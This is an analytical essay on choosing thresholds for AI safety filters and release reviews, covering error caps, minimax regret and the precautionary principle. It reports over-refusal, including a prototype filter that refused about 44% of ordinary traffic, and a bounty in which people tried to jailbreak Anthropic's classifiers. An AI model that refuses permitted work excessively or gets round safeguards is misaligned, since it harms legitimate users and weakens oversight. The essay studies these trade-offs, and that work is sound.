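On 5,000 conversations sampled from Anthropic's chat service, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. On jailbreaks that used techniques held back from training, the system refused 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. The filters would add about 47 false blocks for each attack they stopped if one request in 10,000 were an attack of this kind, and about 4,700 if one in a million were.

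An earlier prototype refused about 44% of the chat service's traffic. The team had prioritized resistance to attack when designing its filters and setting their thresholds. An improved version covering the same topics refused about 1.74% and let fewer of the test attacks through, so most of the prototype's false blocks did not help stop those attacks. Anthropic followed the 2025 system with a successor in 2026.

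A gate can meet a cap on its average rate of false blocks and still wrongly block a few users often. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false blocks was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If harmless chemistry questions make up 1% of harmless traffic, a gate could refuse half of them and still meet a 0.5% cap. Neyman and Pearson accepted this kind of unevenness because they reasoned that if an error is unavoidable, it makes no difference which case it falls on. That reasoning is hard to accept when the same chemistry students are refused repeatedly. Separate caps for different kinds of requests, like the three above, reduce the problem.

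### The cost ratio that a cap implies

Choosing a cap still means acting on some cost ratio, even if nobody states it. Neyman and Pearson illustrated the need to weigh the two errors with a problem the mathematician Laplace had studied: how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction. Whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, they wrote, depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could be used to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

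*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009), a blog post about the Neyman-Pearson rule, explains the hidden balance in economic terms. Loosening the cap slightly gains some detection at the expense of some false blocks, and the rate of exchange between them is a price. Call it t, the extra share of harmful requests caught divided by the extra share of harmless requests blocked. This is the slope of the trade-off curve at the cap. The cap is the best choice only if the lines of equal expected cost have the same slope, which gives:

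**implied R = (1 − π) / (π × t)**

The million-request example has only two settings, so a cap implies a range of values for R. A 0.5% cap on false blocks rules out B, which blocks 5% of harmless requests, and selects A. Any cap from 0.4% to just under 5% does the same. A is the right choice only if R is between about 44 and 5,110, since below 44 it is better to have no gate. Someone who believes that R is 10,000 but accepts the 0.5% cap ends up with total costs of about 104,000, instead of 60,000 with B.

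Provost and Fawcett show how to reach a looser cap exactly by choosing at random between two settings. With a 2% cap, the service could apply B to a random 35% of requests and A to the rest, which would catch about 93% of the harmful ones. But it would do better to use A for every request if R is below 5,110, and B for every request if R is above 5,110. The mixture does as well as the better setting only when R is exactly 5,110, so it makes sense only if there is an independent reason for the cap.

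Equal caps can also imply unequal cost ratios. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) tests a safety classifier under caps of 5% and 10%. Loosening the cap raised the share of harmful requests caught from 78.6% to 88.6%, and the share of harmful answers caught from 93.2% to 97.5%. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, the looser cap is worthwhile for requests when R is above about 5,000, but for answers only when R is above about 11,600. A company that chose 5% over 10% for both would be implying that R is at most about 5,000 for requests, but its R for answers could be more than twice that.

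The cost ratio implied by the cap changes with the base rate. Suppose R is 2,000 and a 0.5% cap keeps the gate at setting A. With 100 harmful requests in a million, A costs 24,000 and B costs 52,000, so the cap selects the better setting. With 1,000 harmful requests in a million, A costs about 204,000 and B about 70,000. The cap still selects A, but A is now better only if R is below about 511.

Some statisticians regard this stability as an advantage. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which the class that may be wrongly flagged becomes half as common as the other. A rule that minimises total errors then lowers its threshold, and its false alarm rate becomes 25.7%, while a rule with a 5% cap keeps the same threshold and stays at 5%. That stability is useful if the proportions changed only because of how the data were collected.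 But if attacks have really become more common, the service should probably accept more false blocks, which a fixed cap prevents.

A more capable model creates a similar problem. If it can give more dangerous help, each missed harm is worse and the true R rises, but the cap stays the same. The model may also attract more attackers, which lowers the R that the cap implies. Suppose the true R rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while the number of harmful requests doubles from 100 to 200. A 0.5% cap that was right before the change would now be right only if R were below about 2,560. The true R need not rise, because greater capability can also make each false block worse, since users lose more when a better model refuses them. Either way, a developer who keeps the old cap for a new model has made a new judgement about costs, perhaps without noticing.

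### What gets caught under a strict cap

A gate that blocks nothing meets any cap on false blocks, so a low false-block rate doesn't show that the gate works. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares a guard model, a language model used as a safety filter, with fine-tuned versions of it. The table shows results for the original and one fine-tuned version as the cap on false blocks in WildChat traffic changes. The harmful test set contains 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

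| Cap on false blocks in WildChat | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, original guard | 0% | 8% | 24% | 62% | 68% |
| Harmful requests caught, fine-tuned guard | 47% | 81% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| XSTest prompts blocked, fine-tuned guard | 0.3% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 32.7% | 46.1% |

Under a 0.5% cap on false blocks, the original guard would have been nearly useless on these requests. The fine-tuned guard caught most of them, but it blocked about 6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, twelve times the rate the cap allowed for ordinary traffic. A cap limits false blocks only in the kind of traffic the developer used to set it.

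Developers often set no cap. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a set of safety tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, notes that safety classifiers commonly use a default threshold of 0.5. For two widely used classifiers, a threshold of around 0.1 gave the best result on a standard score that combines catching harmful content with avoiding false alarms.

Strict caps can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In October 2025 experiments by Chegini and colleagues, a safety classifier did better overall with written reasoning but much worse under a 1% cap on false positives. At its default threshold, the reasoning version caught 76.9% of harmful cases but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. Its detection rate fell to 46.0% under a 5% cap and 32.2% under a 3% cap. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model tested without further training, showed the same pattern. Under a 1% cap, it caught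 16.8% of harmful cases with reasoning and 30.6% without.

These results used the probability that the model assigned to the word "unsafe". When QwQ-32B instead stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, reasoning raised detection under the 1% cap from 10.0% to only 15.5%. Detection was zero on several test sets. The model's stated numbers were limited to a few widely spaced values, so the threshold could not be finely adjusted.

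Reasoning sometimes does better under a strict cap. Chegini and colleagues also tested whether models could spot answers that a source document didn't support. On questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of such answers under a 1% cap with reasoning and 26.6% without, because reasoning produced very few false alarms in that test. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised the figure to 79.2%, but the team reported this remedy for checking facts, not for safety filters. For safety, they told the model to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain, which raised detection with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on one test set. Overall, the versions without reasoning still did better.

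Two papers support the main finding. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small classifier trained to give only a label caught far more than a reasoning model at a strict false-alarm rate. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of a guard's verdicts on text, which suggests that the verdict was usually fixed before the reasoning began. The evidence comes from a limited set of models, so a developer should test its own classifier at the cap it intends to use.

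### Capping missed harms instead

Tong and colleagues recommend capping whichever error matters more. In cancer diagnosis, that means limiting the share of cancers missed and accepting however many false alarms result. The same reasoning would favour capping missed harms at any gate where R is in the thousands. In the million-request example, a 5% cap on missed harms selects B, which is the right choice only if R is between about 5,110 and 950,000.

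If the classifier turns out to be worse than expected, a cap on false blocks lets more harmful requests through, while a cap on missed harms forces the gate to block more harmless ones. Tong and colleagues capped the miss rate in forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 historical records of which only 60 preceded a killing. Their results suggested that accepting false alarms in up to 40% of the records that did not precede a killing could limit the share of killings missed to about 20%, with 90% confidence. Even with a perfect forecasting model, their method could not have guaranteed a miss rate below about 7% at that confidence level, because it uses only half of the 60 cases to choose the threshold.

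A cap on missed harms is hard to verify for AI gates too, because harmful requests are rare. A service can check a cap on false blocks by counting its blocks. Setting A blocks 0.41% of all requests, which is almost exactly its false-block rate because so few requests are harmful. To count missed harms, someone has to find them among the requests that the gate allowed, and under setting B only about one in 950,000 of those is harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. To show with 95% confidence that the gate misses no more than 1% of harmful requests, the service would need at least 299 known harmful requests, all of them caught by the gate. About that many arrive in three million requests.

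Developers therefore write or commission attacks, but these are not a random sample of what real attackers will do. The guarantee from Tong and colleagues holds only if future cases resemble past ones, and attackers look for requests the gate will miss. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If that person finds and shares a reliable method, the miss rate among those who copy it could approach 100% without any change to the gate. Harmless users also reword requests to avoid being blocked, but this reduces false blocks.

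The 2025 Anthropic study illustrates the difficulty. The company recruited outsiders to attack the system, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But they attacked the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points was evaluated with automated tests, so the human testing is weak evidence of how many attacks that version would miss.

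The miss rate also depended on what counted as a harmful answer. Nine of the submitted jailbreaks got answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give, but none got answers to more than five when full detail was required. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. A cap on the classifier's misses would not have covered that fault.

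A service can try to cap both errors, but there may be no setting that meets both caps. If it allows at most 0.5% false blocks and 5% missed harms, A misses too many harmful requests and B blocks too many harmless ones. Choosing at random between A and B doesn't help either, since a mixture that meets the first cap catches only about 90.2% of harmful requests, short of the 95% required. The service then has to find a better classifier, relax one of the caps, or shut down. To decide which cap to relax, it has to compare how bad the two errors are.

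## Choosing the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret

People who disagree about the cost ratio, and about how likely each value is, may still agree on its limits. Suppose everyone involved in the million-request service accepts that a missed harm is between 100 and 100,000 times as bad as a false block. They can then choose a setting using either of two well-known rules that require only those limits.

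The statistician Abraham Wald studied *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. For a gate, that is the setting with the lowest maximum cost. In 1951 Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, which compares each setting with the best one available in the same circumstances, instead of with a perfect gate:

**regret of a setting at R = its total cost at R − the lowest total cost available at R**

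The rule is to find the largest regret each threshold could have, then choose the threshold with the smallest such regret. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, describes this choice as "uniformly nearest to optimal".

| | Cost if R = 100 | Cost if R = 100,000 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 5,000 | 1,004,000 | 854,000 |
| Setting B | 50,100 | 150,000 | 45,100 |

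Both rules favour B here. If the agreed upper limit were 10,000 instead, A would cost at most 104,000, compared with 60,000 for B in the same case, so A's largest regret would fall to 44,000. B's largest regret would still be 45,100, because it occurs at R = 100. Minimax regret would then narrowly favour A, while maximin would still favour B because its highest possible cost, 60,000, is lower than A's.

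The two rules differ because both settings cost more as R rises, so the worst case is always at the top of the range. Following maximin therefore means acting as if R were certain to be at its upper limit. Minimax regret uses both limits. When there are two settings and the cost of a false block is fixed, it reduces to a comparison with the midpoint of the range:

**choose B when (lowest R + highest R) / 2 > break-even ratio**

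If the lowest value is 100, the better choice changes from A to B once the highest value passes about 10,100.

Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic". Manski explains that someone who uses it to choose a medical treatment will often ignore the results of a clinical trial, whatever they are. Maximin is also sensitive to costs unrelated to the decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives the example of a plan for power stations that changes because of the cost of hydrogen infrastructure. Suppose that, at the gate, R is at most 10,000 and an unrelated expense of 200,000 arises only if R is low. The worst case is now a low R, so maximin favours A. The expense is the same under both settings, so it cancels out of the regrets.

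Minimax regret has the same problem with units as averages of cost ratios. If we fix the cost of a missed harm at 1 and let a false block cost between 0.00001 and 0.01, R again ranges from 100 to 100,000. A's largest regret is now 8.5 missed harms and B's is 451, so A is better. As with expected cost, we have to know which of the two costs is in doubt.

### Using both settings

Mixing the settings can reduce the largest regret further. If R is between 100 and 10,000, the service could apply B to a random 49% of requests and A to the rest. Its largest regret would then be about 22,300, about half that of either setting alone. If R could be as high as 100,000, the best mixture applies B to 95% of requests and lowers the largest regret only from 45,100 to 42,800.

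Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) illustrates this with records of young offenders in Utah. Judges confined 11% of them, and 23% of those confined committed no new offence within two years. Of the other 89%, 41% did not reoffend. If nothing is assumed about how either group would have fared with the other sentence, confining everyone could lower the share who do not reoffend by up to 45 percentage points compared with the best policy, and confining no one could lower it by up to 55. Confining everyone is therefore the minimax-regret choice of the two, although the offenders who were not confined did better. Confining a random 55% would reduce the largest regret to about 25 points.

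Few people would accept sentencing by lottery. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this research, notes that random rules have very limited practical use because it is hard to imagine a policymaker adopting one. A software gate could easily choose between A and B at random, but an attacker blocked under B could resend the request until it was handled under A. To prevent this, the service would have to assign settings by user rather than by request, and users given the stricter setting might reasonably object. If the classifier can run at a threshold between A and B, using that threshold will usually be better than randomizing, because most trade-off curves lie above the straight line joining two of their points.

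### Error rates and the size of the loss

An error cap limits how often a mistake happens, regardless of how much damage it does. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, criticises medical researchers for designing trials this way. By convention, they allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10 to 20% chance of rejecting one that is better by a specified amount. Manski argues that the theory of hypothesis testing gives no reason for choosing these rates or for tolerating one error more than the other.

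His 2019 paper gives a hypothetical example in which patients with a usually fatal cancer live for one year on average with the standard treatment. With a new treatment they would live for either four months or five years, and nobody knows which. Wrongly adopting the new treatment would lose them eight months of life, and wrongly rejecting it would lose them four years. The regret of a test is the probability of an error multiplied by the loss that error causes.

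| | Regret if the new treatment is worse | Regret if the new treatment is better | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test (5% wrong adoption, 20% wrong rejection) | 1/30 of a year | 4/5 of a year | 4/5 of a year |
| Reversed test (20% wrong adoption, 5% wrong rejection) | 2/15 of a year | 1/5 of a year | 1/5 of a year |

Swapping the two error rates cuts the largest regret from about 292 days to 73, because the conventional test has a large chance of the larger loss and a small chance of the smaller one. The conventional test still has the lower expected loss, but only when the chance that the new treatment is better is below one in seven.

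The same multiplication gives the regret that a conventional trial design allows. In a melanoma trial that Manski discusses, the investigators considered a difference of 5 percentage points in survival important and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which amounts to accepting a regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep regret within that limit, assuming that a common side effect of surgery reduces a patient's welfare by a fifth.

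Some people think one kind of mistake is worse than another, even when the losses are equal. To allow for this, Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, multiplies the largest regret from adopting a bad treatment by a weight K. The best rule then minimises the larger of that product and the largest regret from rejecting a good treatment. When K is 1 and the estimated benefit follows a normal distribution, the best rule is to adopt the treatment whenever the estimate is above zero. A higher K requires stronger evidence.

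According to Opocher's account of Tetenov's results, a 5% significance test in this normal model is equivalent to setting K at about 102, and a 1% test to setting it at about 970. Someone who uses the 5% test therefore treats a loss from wrongly adopting a treatment as about 102 times as bad as an equal loss from wrongly rejecting one. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) likewise shows that the ordinary minimax-regret rule, which weights both regrets equally, requires less evidence than tests at the 1% or 5% level.

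R includes the size of the harm, while K measures an extra aversion to one kind of mistake. A developer who sets a high R because an attack would be terrible, and then adds a large K for the same reason, counts the harm twice. With R between 100 and 100,000, A would be the better setting only for someone who weighted regret about unnecessary blocking at least 19 times as heavily as regret about missed harm.

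### When the risk estimates are unreliable

The comparison of A and B assumes that their error rates are known. Dominitz and Manski (2026) study what happens when risk estimates may be wrong in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*. They call the joint choice of a prediction model and a threshold the "prediction-threshold problem". Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to monitor a patient or treat the disease aggressively. If the probability of disease is known, the best threshold is the one in Elkan's rule for known costs.

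If the doctor knows only that the probability lies within a range, and everyone in a group must get the same treatment, minimax regret again uses the midpoint. The doctor should treat the group if the midpoint is above the threshold. With no information, the range is 0 to 100% and the midpoint is 50%. For a gate, this would mean blocking every request whenever R exceeded 1.

Knowing the base rate narrows the range a lot. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and 10% of requests are about chemistry. Even if every harmful request is about chemistry, at most 0.1% of chemistry requests are harmful. The midpoint is then 0.05%, so blocking the whole category minimises worst-case regret only if R is above 1,999.

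Dominitz and Manski also ran a numerical test with four equally common groups of patients. They considered 194,481 combinations of true risks and 6,561 combinations of thresholds, and measured welfare on a scale from 0 (untreated illness) to 1 (perfect health). In one version, the groups differed in how burdensome the treatment was, so their correct thresholds were 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. The table shows the largest regret with unlimited data. "One threshold" means the best single threshold for all four groups.

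| Prediction used for each group | One threshold | Correct threshold for each group |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in the group | 0.28 | 0 |
| Average risk across all groups | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Linear model | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Logit model (an S-shaped curve) | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Choosing a treatment for each group from its burden alone, without the predictions, gave a maximum regret of 0.20. Using perfect predictions with a single threshold gave a higher maximum regret. This is a strong argument against using one threshold for categories of request that differ greatly in severity, even when the classifier is accurate.

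The theoretically correct threshold may not be the best one if the model is wrong. In another version, the correct threshold was 50% for every group, but the linear model's largest regret was 0.34 at that threshold and 0.30 at 30% or 70%. Adding the true assumption that risk never falls from one group to the next helped far more, reducing the linear model's largest regret to 0.08 at the 50% threshold. Samples of 40 patients gave broadly similar results to unlimited data.

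A company that sells a classifier can let its customers set the threshold if the predicted probabilities are accurate, because each customer can then calculate the correct threshold from its own costs. Dominitz and Manski show that if the probabilities are inaccurate, choosing the model and the threshold together can give a smaller regret. They also explain how to extend the method to cases where the costs are estimated too, which are closest to an AI developer's position, but they report no numerical results for that extension.

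### Choosing the limits

The most obvious objection to minimax regret is that the limits determine the answer. Raising the highest plausible R from 10,000 to 11,000 changes the better setting from A to B. If blocking every request is also an option, it has the smallest worst-case regret once the upper limit passes about 1.9 million. Someone worried about an attack that kills thousands could easily propose a higher limit. Opocher reports a related criticism, that the worst cases in these calculations are often implausible.

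One reply is that limits are easier to agree on than exact values. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement, while those from strong assumptions provoke disputes. He also criticises "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Two teams that insist on R = 1,000 and R = 50,000 might both accept a range from 100 to 100,000. The service can also publish the value at which the choice changes, so people need only argue about whether R could exceed 10,100. Minimax regret can't settle that disagreement if it remains.

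Research may narrow the range of R, and minimax regret also sets a limit on how much to spend on it. With R between 100 and 100,000, a service choosing between A and B has a largest regret of 45,100 false blocks per million requests. A study that revealed R exactly would leave only its own cost as regret, so it is worth buying if that cost is equivalent to fewer false blocks than this. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) applies this reasoning to policies that can be accepted, rejected or studied further. Its "A-value" is the most that another study can cost and still be worth doing. The paper calculates it for 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the first. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. Only three programmes would have justified a study costing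 $500,000.

### Options that nobody chooses

The choice between two settings can also depend on a third one that nobody selects. Suppose again that R is between 100 and 10,000. An engineer proposes setting C, which catches 99.5% of harmful requests and blocks 5.3% of harmless ones.

| | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 44,000 | 46,000 |
| Setting B | 45,100 | 45,100 |
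| Setting C | | about 48,000 |

Adding C to the list changes the choice from A to B. At R = 10,000, C costs less than B, which increases A's regret. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this kind of reversal in 1954. It seems odd for a service to block 46,000 more requests because of a proposal it rejected, and anyone who wanted a stricter gate could try to get one by adding options to the list.

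This kind of manipulation has limits. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that under minimax regret, adding an option that is worse than another in all circumstances can't change the choice. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a broader condition, under which adding options that are never strictly the best doesn't change the choice among the existing ones. Having no gate and blocking everything are never strictly the best when R is between 100 and 10,000, so listing them makes no difference. Listing C does make a difference because it is the best setting at high values of R. A service can reduce the problem by listing every threshold its classifier can use, although a new classifier would still change the list.

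### Leaving out the probabilities

Minimax regret gives full weight to the limits of the range, however unlikely they are. If R had a one in 1,000 chance of being 100,000 and were otherwise 100, A would have a much lower expected cost than B, but minimax regret would still favour B. Although the rule doesn't ask for probabilities, with two settings and a fixed cost for false blocks it makes the same choice as minimising expected cost with a 50% chance of each limit.

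Manski accepts averaging when people have credible probabilities, but argues that they often don't. He quotes the statistician James Berger, who warned that a Bayesian analysis can be "terrible in a practical sense" if it starts from unsuitable probabilities. People setting a review threshold may know some of the probabilities but not others. A service that has measured its base rate should use it and apply worst-case reasoning only to R.

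*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) describes a compromise called minimax *expected* regret, which uses a set of possible probabilities. Suppose R is either 100 or 100,000, and experts put the chance of the higher value at between 1% and 4%. A's expected regret is at most 4% of 854,000, or about 34,200. B's is at most 99% of 45,100, or about 44,600, so A is better. If one expert says 10%, A's largest expected regret rises to 85,400 and B is better.

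Halpern and Leung also describe a version in which less credible estimates get less weight. If the 10% estimate gets half the weight of the others, A's figure falls to 42,700 and A is better again. If it gets 55% of their weight, A's figure is about 47,000 and B is better.

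## The precautionary principle as a rule for unequal errors

Expected cost and minimax regret treat the two errors alike until someone supplies their costs, whereas the *precautionary principle* gives priority to avoiding missed harms from the start. It developed in environmental law, where wrongly allowing an activity can cause irreversible damage, and it now comes up in arguments about whether companies should release powerful AI models.

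The precautionary principle has no generally agreed wording, but each version combines three things: the evidence of harm that triggers the rule, how grave the harm must be, and the response the rule requires. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) quotes the first three versions in the table, one of them from the philosopher Daniel Steel. The last version in the table is the catchphrase version that Sunstein (2008) criticises in *Precautions & nature*.

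| Version | Evidence | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Less than full scientific certainty | Serious or irreversible damage | Don't postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Cause and effect not fully established | Harm to health or the environment | Take precautionary measures |
| Steel's catastrophe version | A scientifically plausible mechanism | Catastrophe | End the activity or restrict it significantly |
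| "Better safe than sorry" | Any doubt about safety | Any risk of harm | Avoid the activity until its safety is established |

A vague version of the precautionary principle is hard to apply. The European Union's treaty describes the principle as enabling a rapid response to "a possible danger" to health or the environment. The philosophers Carter and Peterson find this too vague to be a useful decision rule because it doesn't specify how likely the danger must be or what the response should be.

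### Weak and strong versions

The Rio Declaration contains the standard weak version, under which lack of proof that something is dangerous doesn't justify inaction. Reviewers may still compare costs, because the Declaration covers only cost-effective measures. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that this version is compatible with a weak form of its supposed rival, the innovation principle, which tells regulators to consider how their rules affect innovation. Both weak principles amount to counting the full costs of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing. In Kaivanto's model, regulators should stop an innovation if the cost ratio R is very high, allow it if R is very low, and wait and monitor in between.

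*Strong* versions of the principle require whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Suppose reviewers must block anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, whatever the cost of blocking it. Under the rule for known costs, that threshold is correct only if R is 999,999. If the proposer must prove there is no risk at all, no finite R is high enough to justify the requirement. The million-request service could meet that standard only by closing, because even setting B lets one harmful request through.

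A strong version of the principle therefore sets the threshold without considering how bad a false block would be. An error cap does this too, but it limits the gate's error rate, while a strong precautionary rule limits the risk in each case.

### The argument for strictness

Few people would defend a strong version for every kind of harm. The usual argument is about a narrower set of cases and has three premises:

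1. Wrongly allowing the activity could be catastrophic or irreversible.
2. Nobody can estimate the probability of that outcome.
3. Waiting has a limited cost, and people can make up the loss later.

If all three are true, blocking risks a modest loss while allowing carries an unknown chance of disaster, so the gate should block until the evidence improves.

Most mistakes by a request filter are neither catastrophic nor irreversible. A few kinds of request, such as those for help with biological weapons, could contribute to a catastrophe, which supports a strict rule for those requests alone. In a release review, whether a mistake can be reversed depends largely on how the model is released. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo harm already done. It can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model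 behaves, because anyone can copy them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists controlled online access and staged release to limited groups among the options.

Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if waiting would provide useful information. Suppose a company has a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it gains 150 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it isn't. Immediate release is worth 135 − 100 = 35 on average. If three months of testing would cost 10 and show whether the model is dangerous, the company could release it only if it was safe, which is worth 135 − 10 = 125 on average. But if the company could withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 50, immediate release would be worth 135 − 5 = 130, slightly more than testing first.

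The claim that nobody can estimate the probability is more plausible for new models than for ordinary requests. A service can count insults, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies uncertainty about later effects as a particular difficulty in deciding whether to release a model. Its open problems also include how developers could apply their criteria for acceptable risk more consistently.

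Still, many decisions don't require an exact probability. If everyone agrees that the chance of harm is at least 0.01% and that R is at least 20,000, the gate should block, because the threshold is at most about 0.005%. If R could be as low as 1,000, the threshold could be as high as 0.1%, and reviewers would need a better estimate.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) shows how to work with uncertain estimates. It models a company's choice between releasing a new model to everyone and giving it first to defenders, so that attackers stay one generation behind. For each new model in a series, the paper repeats the calculation 150 times with different values for the uncertain inputs and reports how often early access for defenders is the best choice. The benefit of releasing to defenders first depends on the gap in capability between successive models, not on the newest model's capability. The results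 are reliable only if the input ranges are, but reviewers can dispute each range separately.

Sometimes even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Boyer-Kassem cites Stirling and Gee, who think that precaution matters most in this situation. One of their examples is the unexpected damage that refrigerant gases did to the ozone layer. No probability estimate can cover a harm that nobody has thought of. But blocking can also have unforeseen consequences, so this kind of ignorance doesn't automatically favour strictness.

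The premise that waiting does little harm is true of many refusals. A student who is wrongly refused can reword the question or look up the answer elsewhere. The premise is much weaker if the user is an engineer trying to stop a cyberattack, or if the gate is holding back a model that could speed up medical research.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most ambitious case that waiting does serious harm. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

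Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching a superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises average life expectancy when:

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any x below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the cut-off would be 33%.

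That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also derives a formula for how long to wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. The table shows some of its results.

| Risk at the start | Falls by 1% a year | Falls by 10% a year | Falls by 50% a year | Falls by 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
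| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The formula sets a review threshold, the level to which the risk must fall before launch. The threshold is about 19% if research reduces the risk by 10% a year and about 3% if it reduces the risk by 50% a year. Faster research justifies a stricter threshold because each year of waiting removes a larger share of the risk.

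In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after a system capable enough to launch becomes available for study. In that case, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, Bostrom recommends using their results to decide when to launch rather than fixing a date in advance.

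The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using the actual death rate lowers the threshold for the next few years from about 19% to about 6%. A starting risk of 20% would then justify waiting for years instead of eight months.

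The model also counts only people already alive. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years at its present size, extinction would destroy a million years of future life for every person alive today. If launching affected that future only by risking extinction, the 97% cut-off would fall to about 0.14%. The cut-off would be higher if superintelligence also protected humanity from other dangers, as Bostrom thinks it could. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though it called any such estimate very speculative. It added that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

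Another problem is that Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement in the model, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would reject that exchange, so average life expectancy can't be all that matters.

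In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. The analysis leaves out future generations, and the paper lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less cooperative countries or into the military, or hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances more abruptly once it ends.

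These objections weaken the case for haste, but they don't show that waiting does only limited, reversible harm. If someone dies because a life-saving technology was delayed, the harm is permanent.

### Arguments over AI releases

Supporters of the precautionary principle have applied it to AI as a whole. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an obligation under international law to regulate AI. The principle began in environmental law but has spread to public health and potentially dangerous technologies, so the paper considers how it applies to the threat of human extinction from AI.

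In July 2026, Axios' *First look* reported on a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan would slow research, require more openness from AI companies, and spread power across more companies and countries. The group argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can gain time to prepare for it.

Bostrom's figures give a rough way to assess a delay in launching superintelligence. About 62 million people die each year, out of about 8.2 billion. Even if superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths from the day it launched, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. People who disagree about the delay can therefore ask how much each extra year would lower that chance.

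Opponents of precaution often dispute how much harm waiting does. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks argues that speculative risks don't justify withholding the most capable open models. OpenAI had approved the release of an open model partly because it was less capable than the best closed ones, and Meta had delayed its largest open model. Brooks warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could lead to "a new form of digital feudalism". If he is right, caution could both delay access to a better model by some months and concentrate power in a way that might be hard to reverse.

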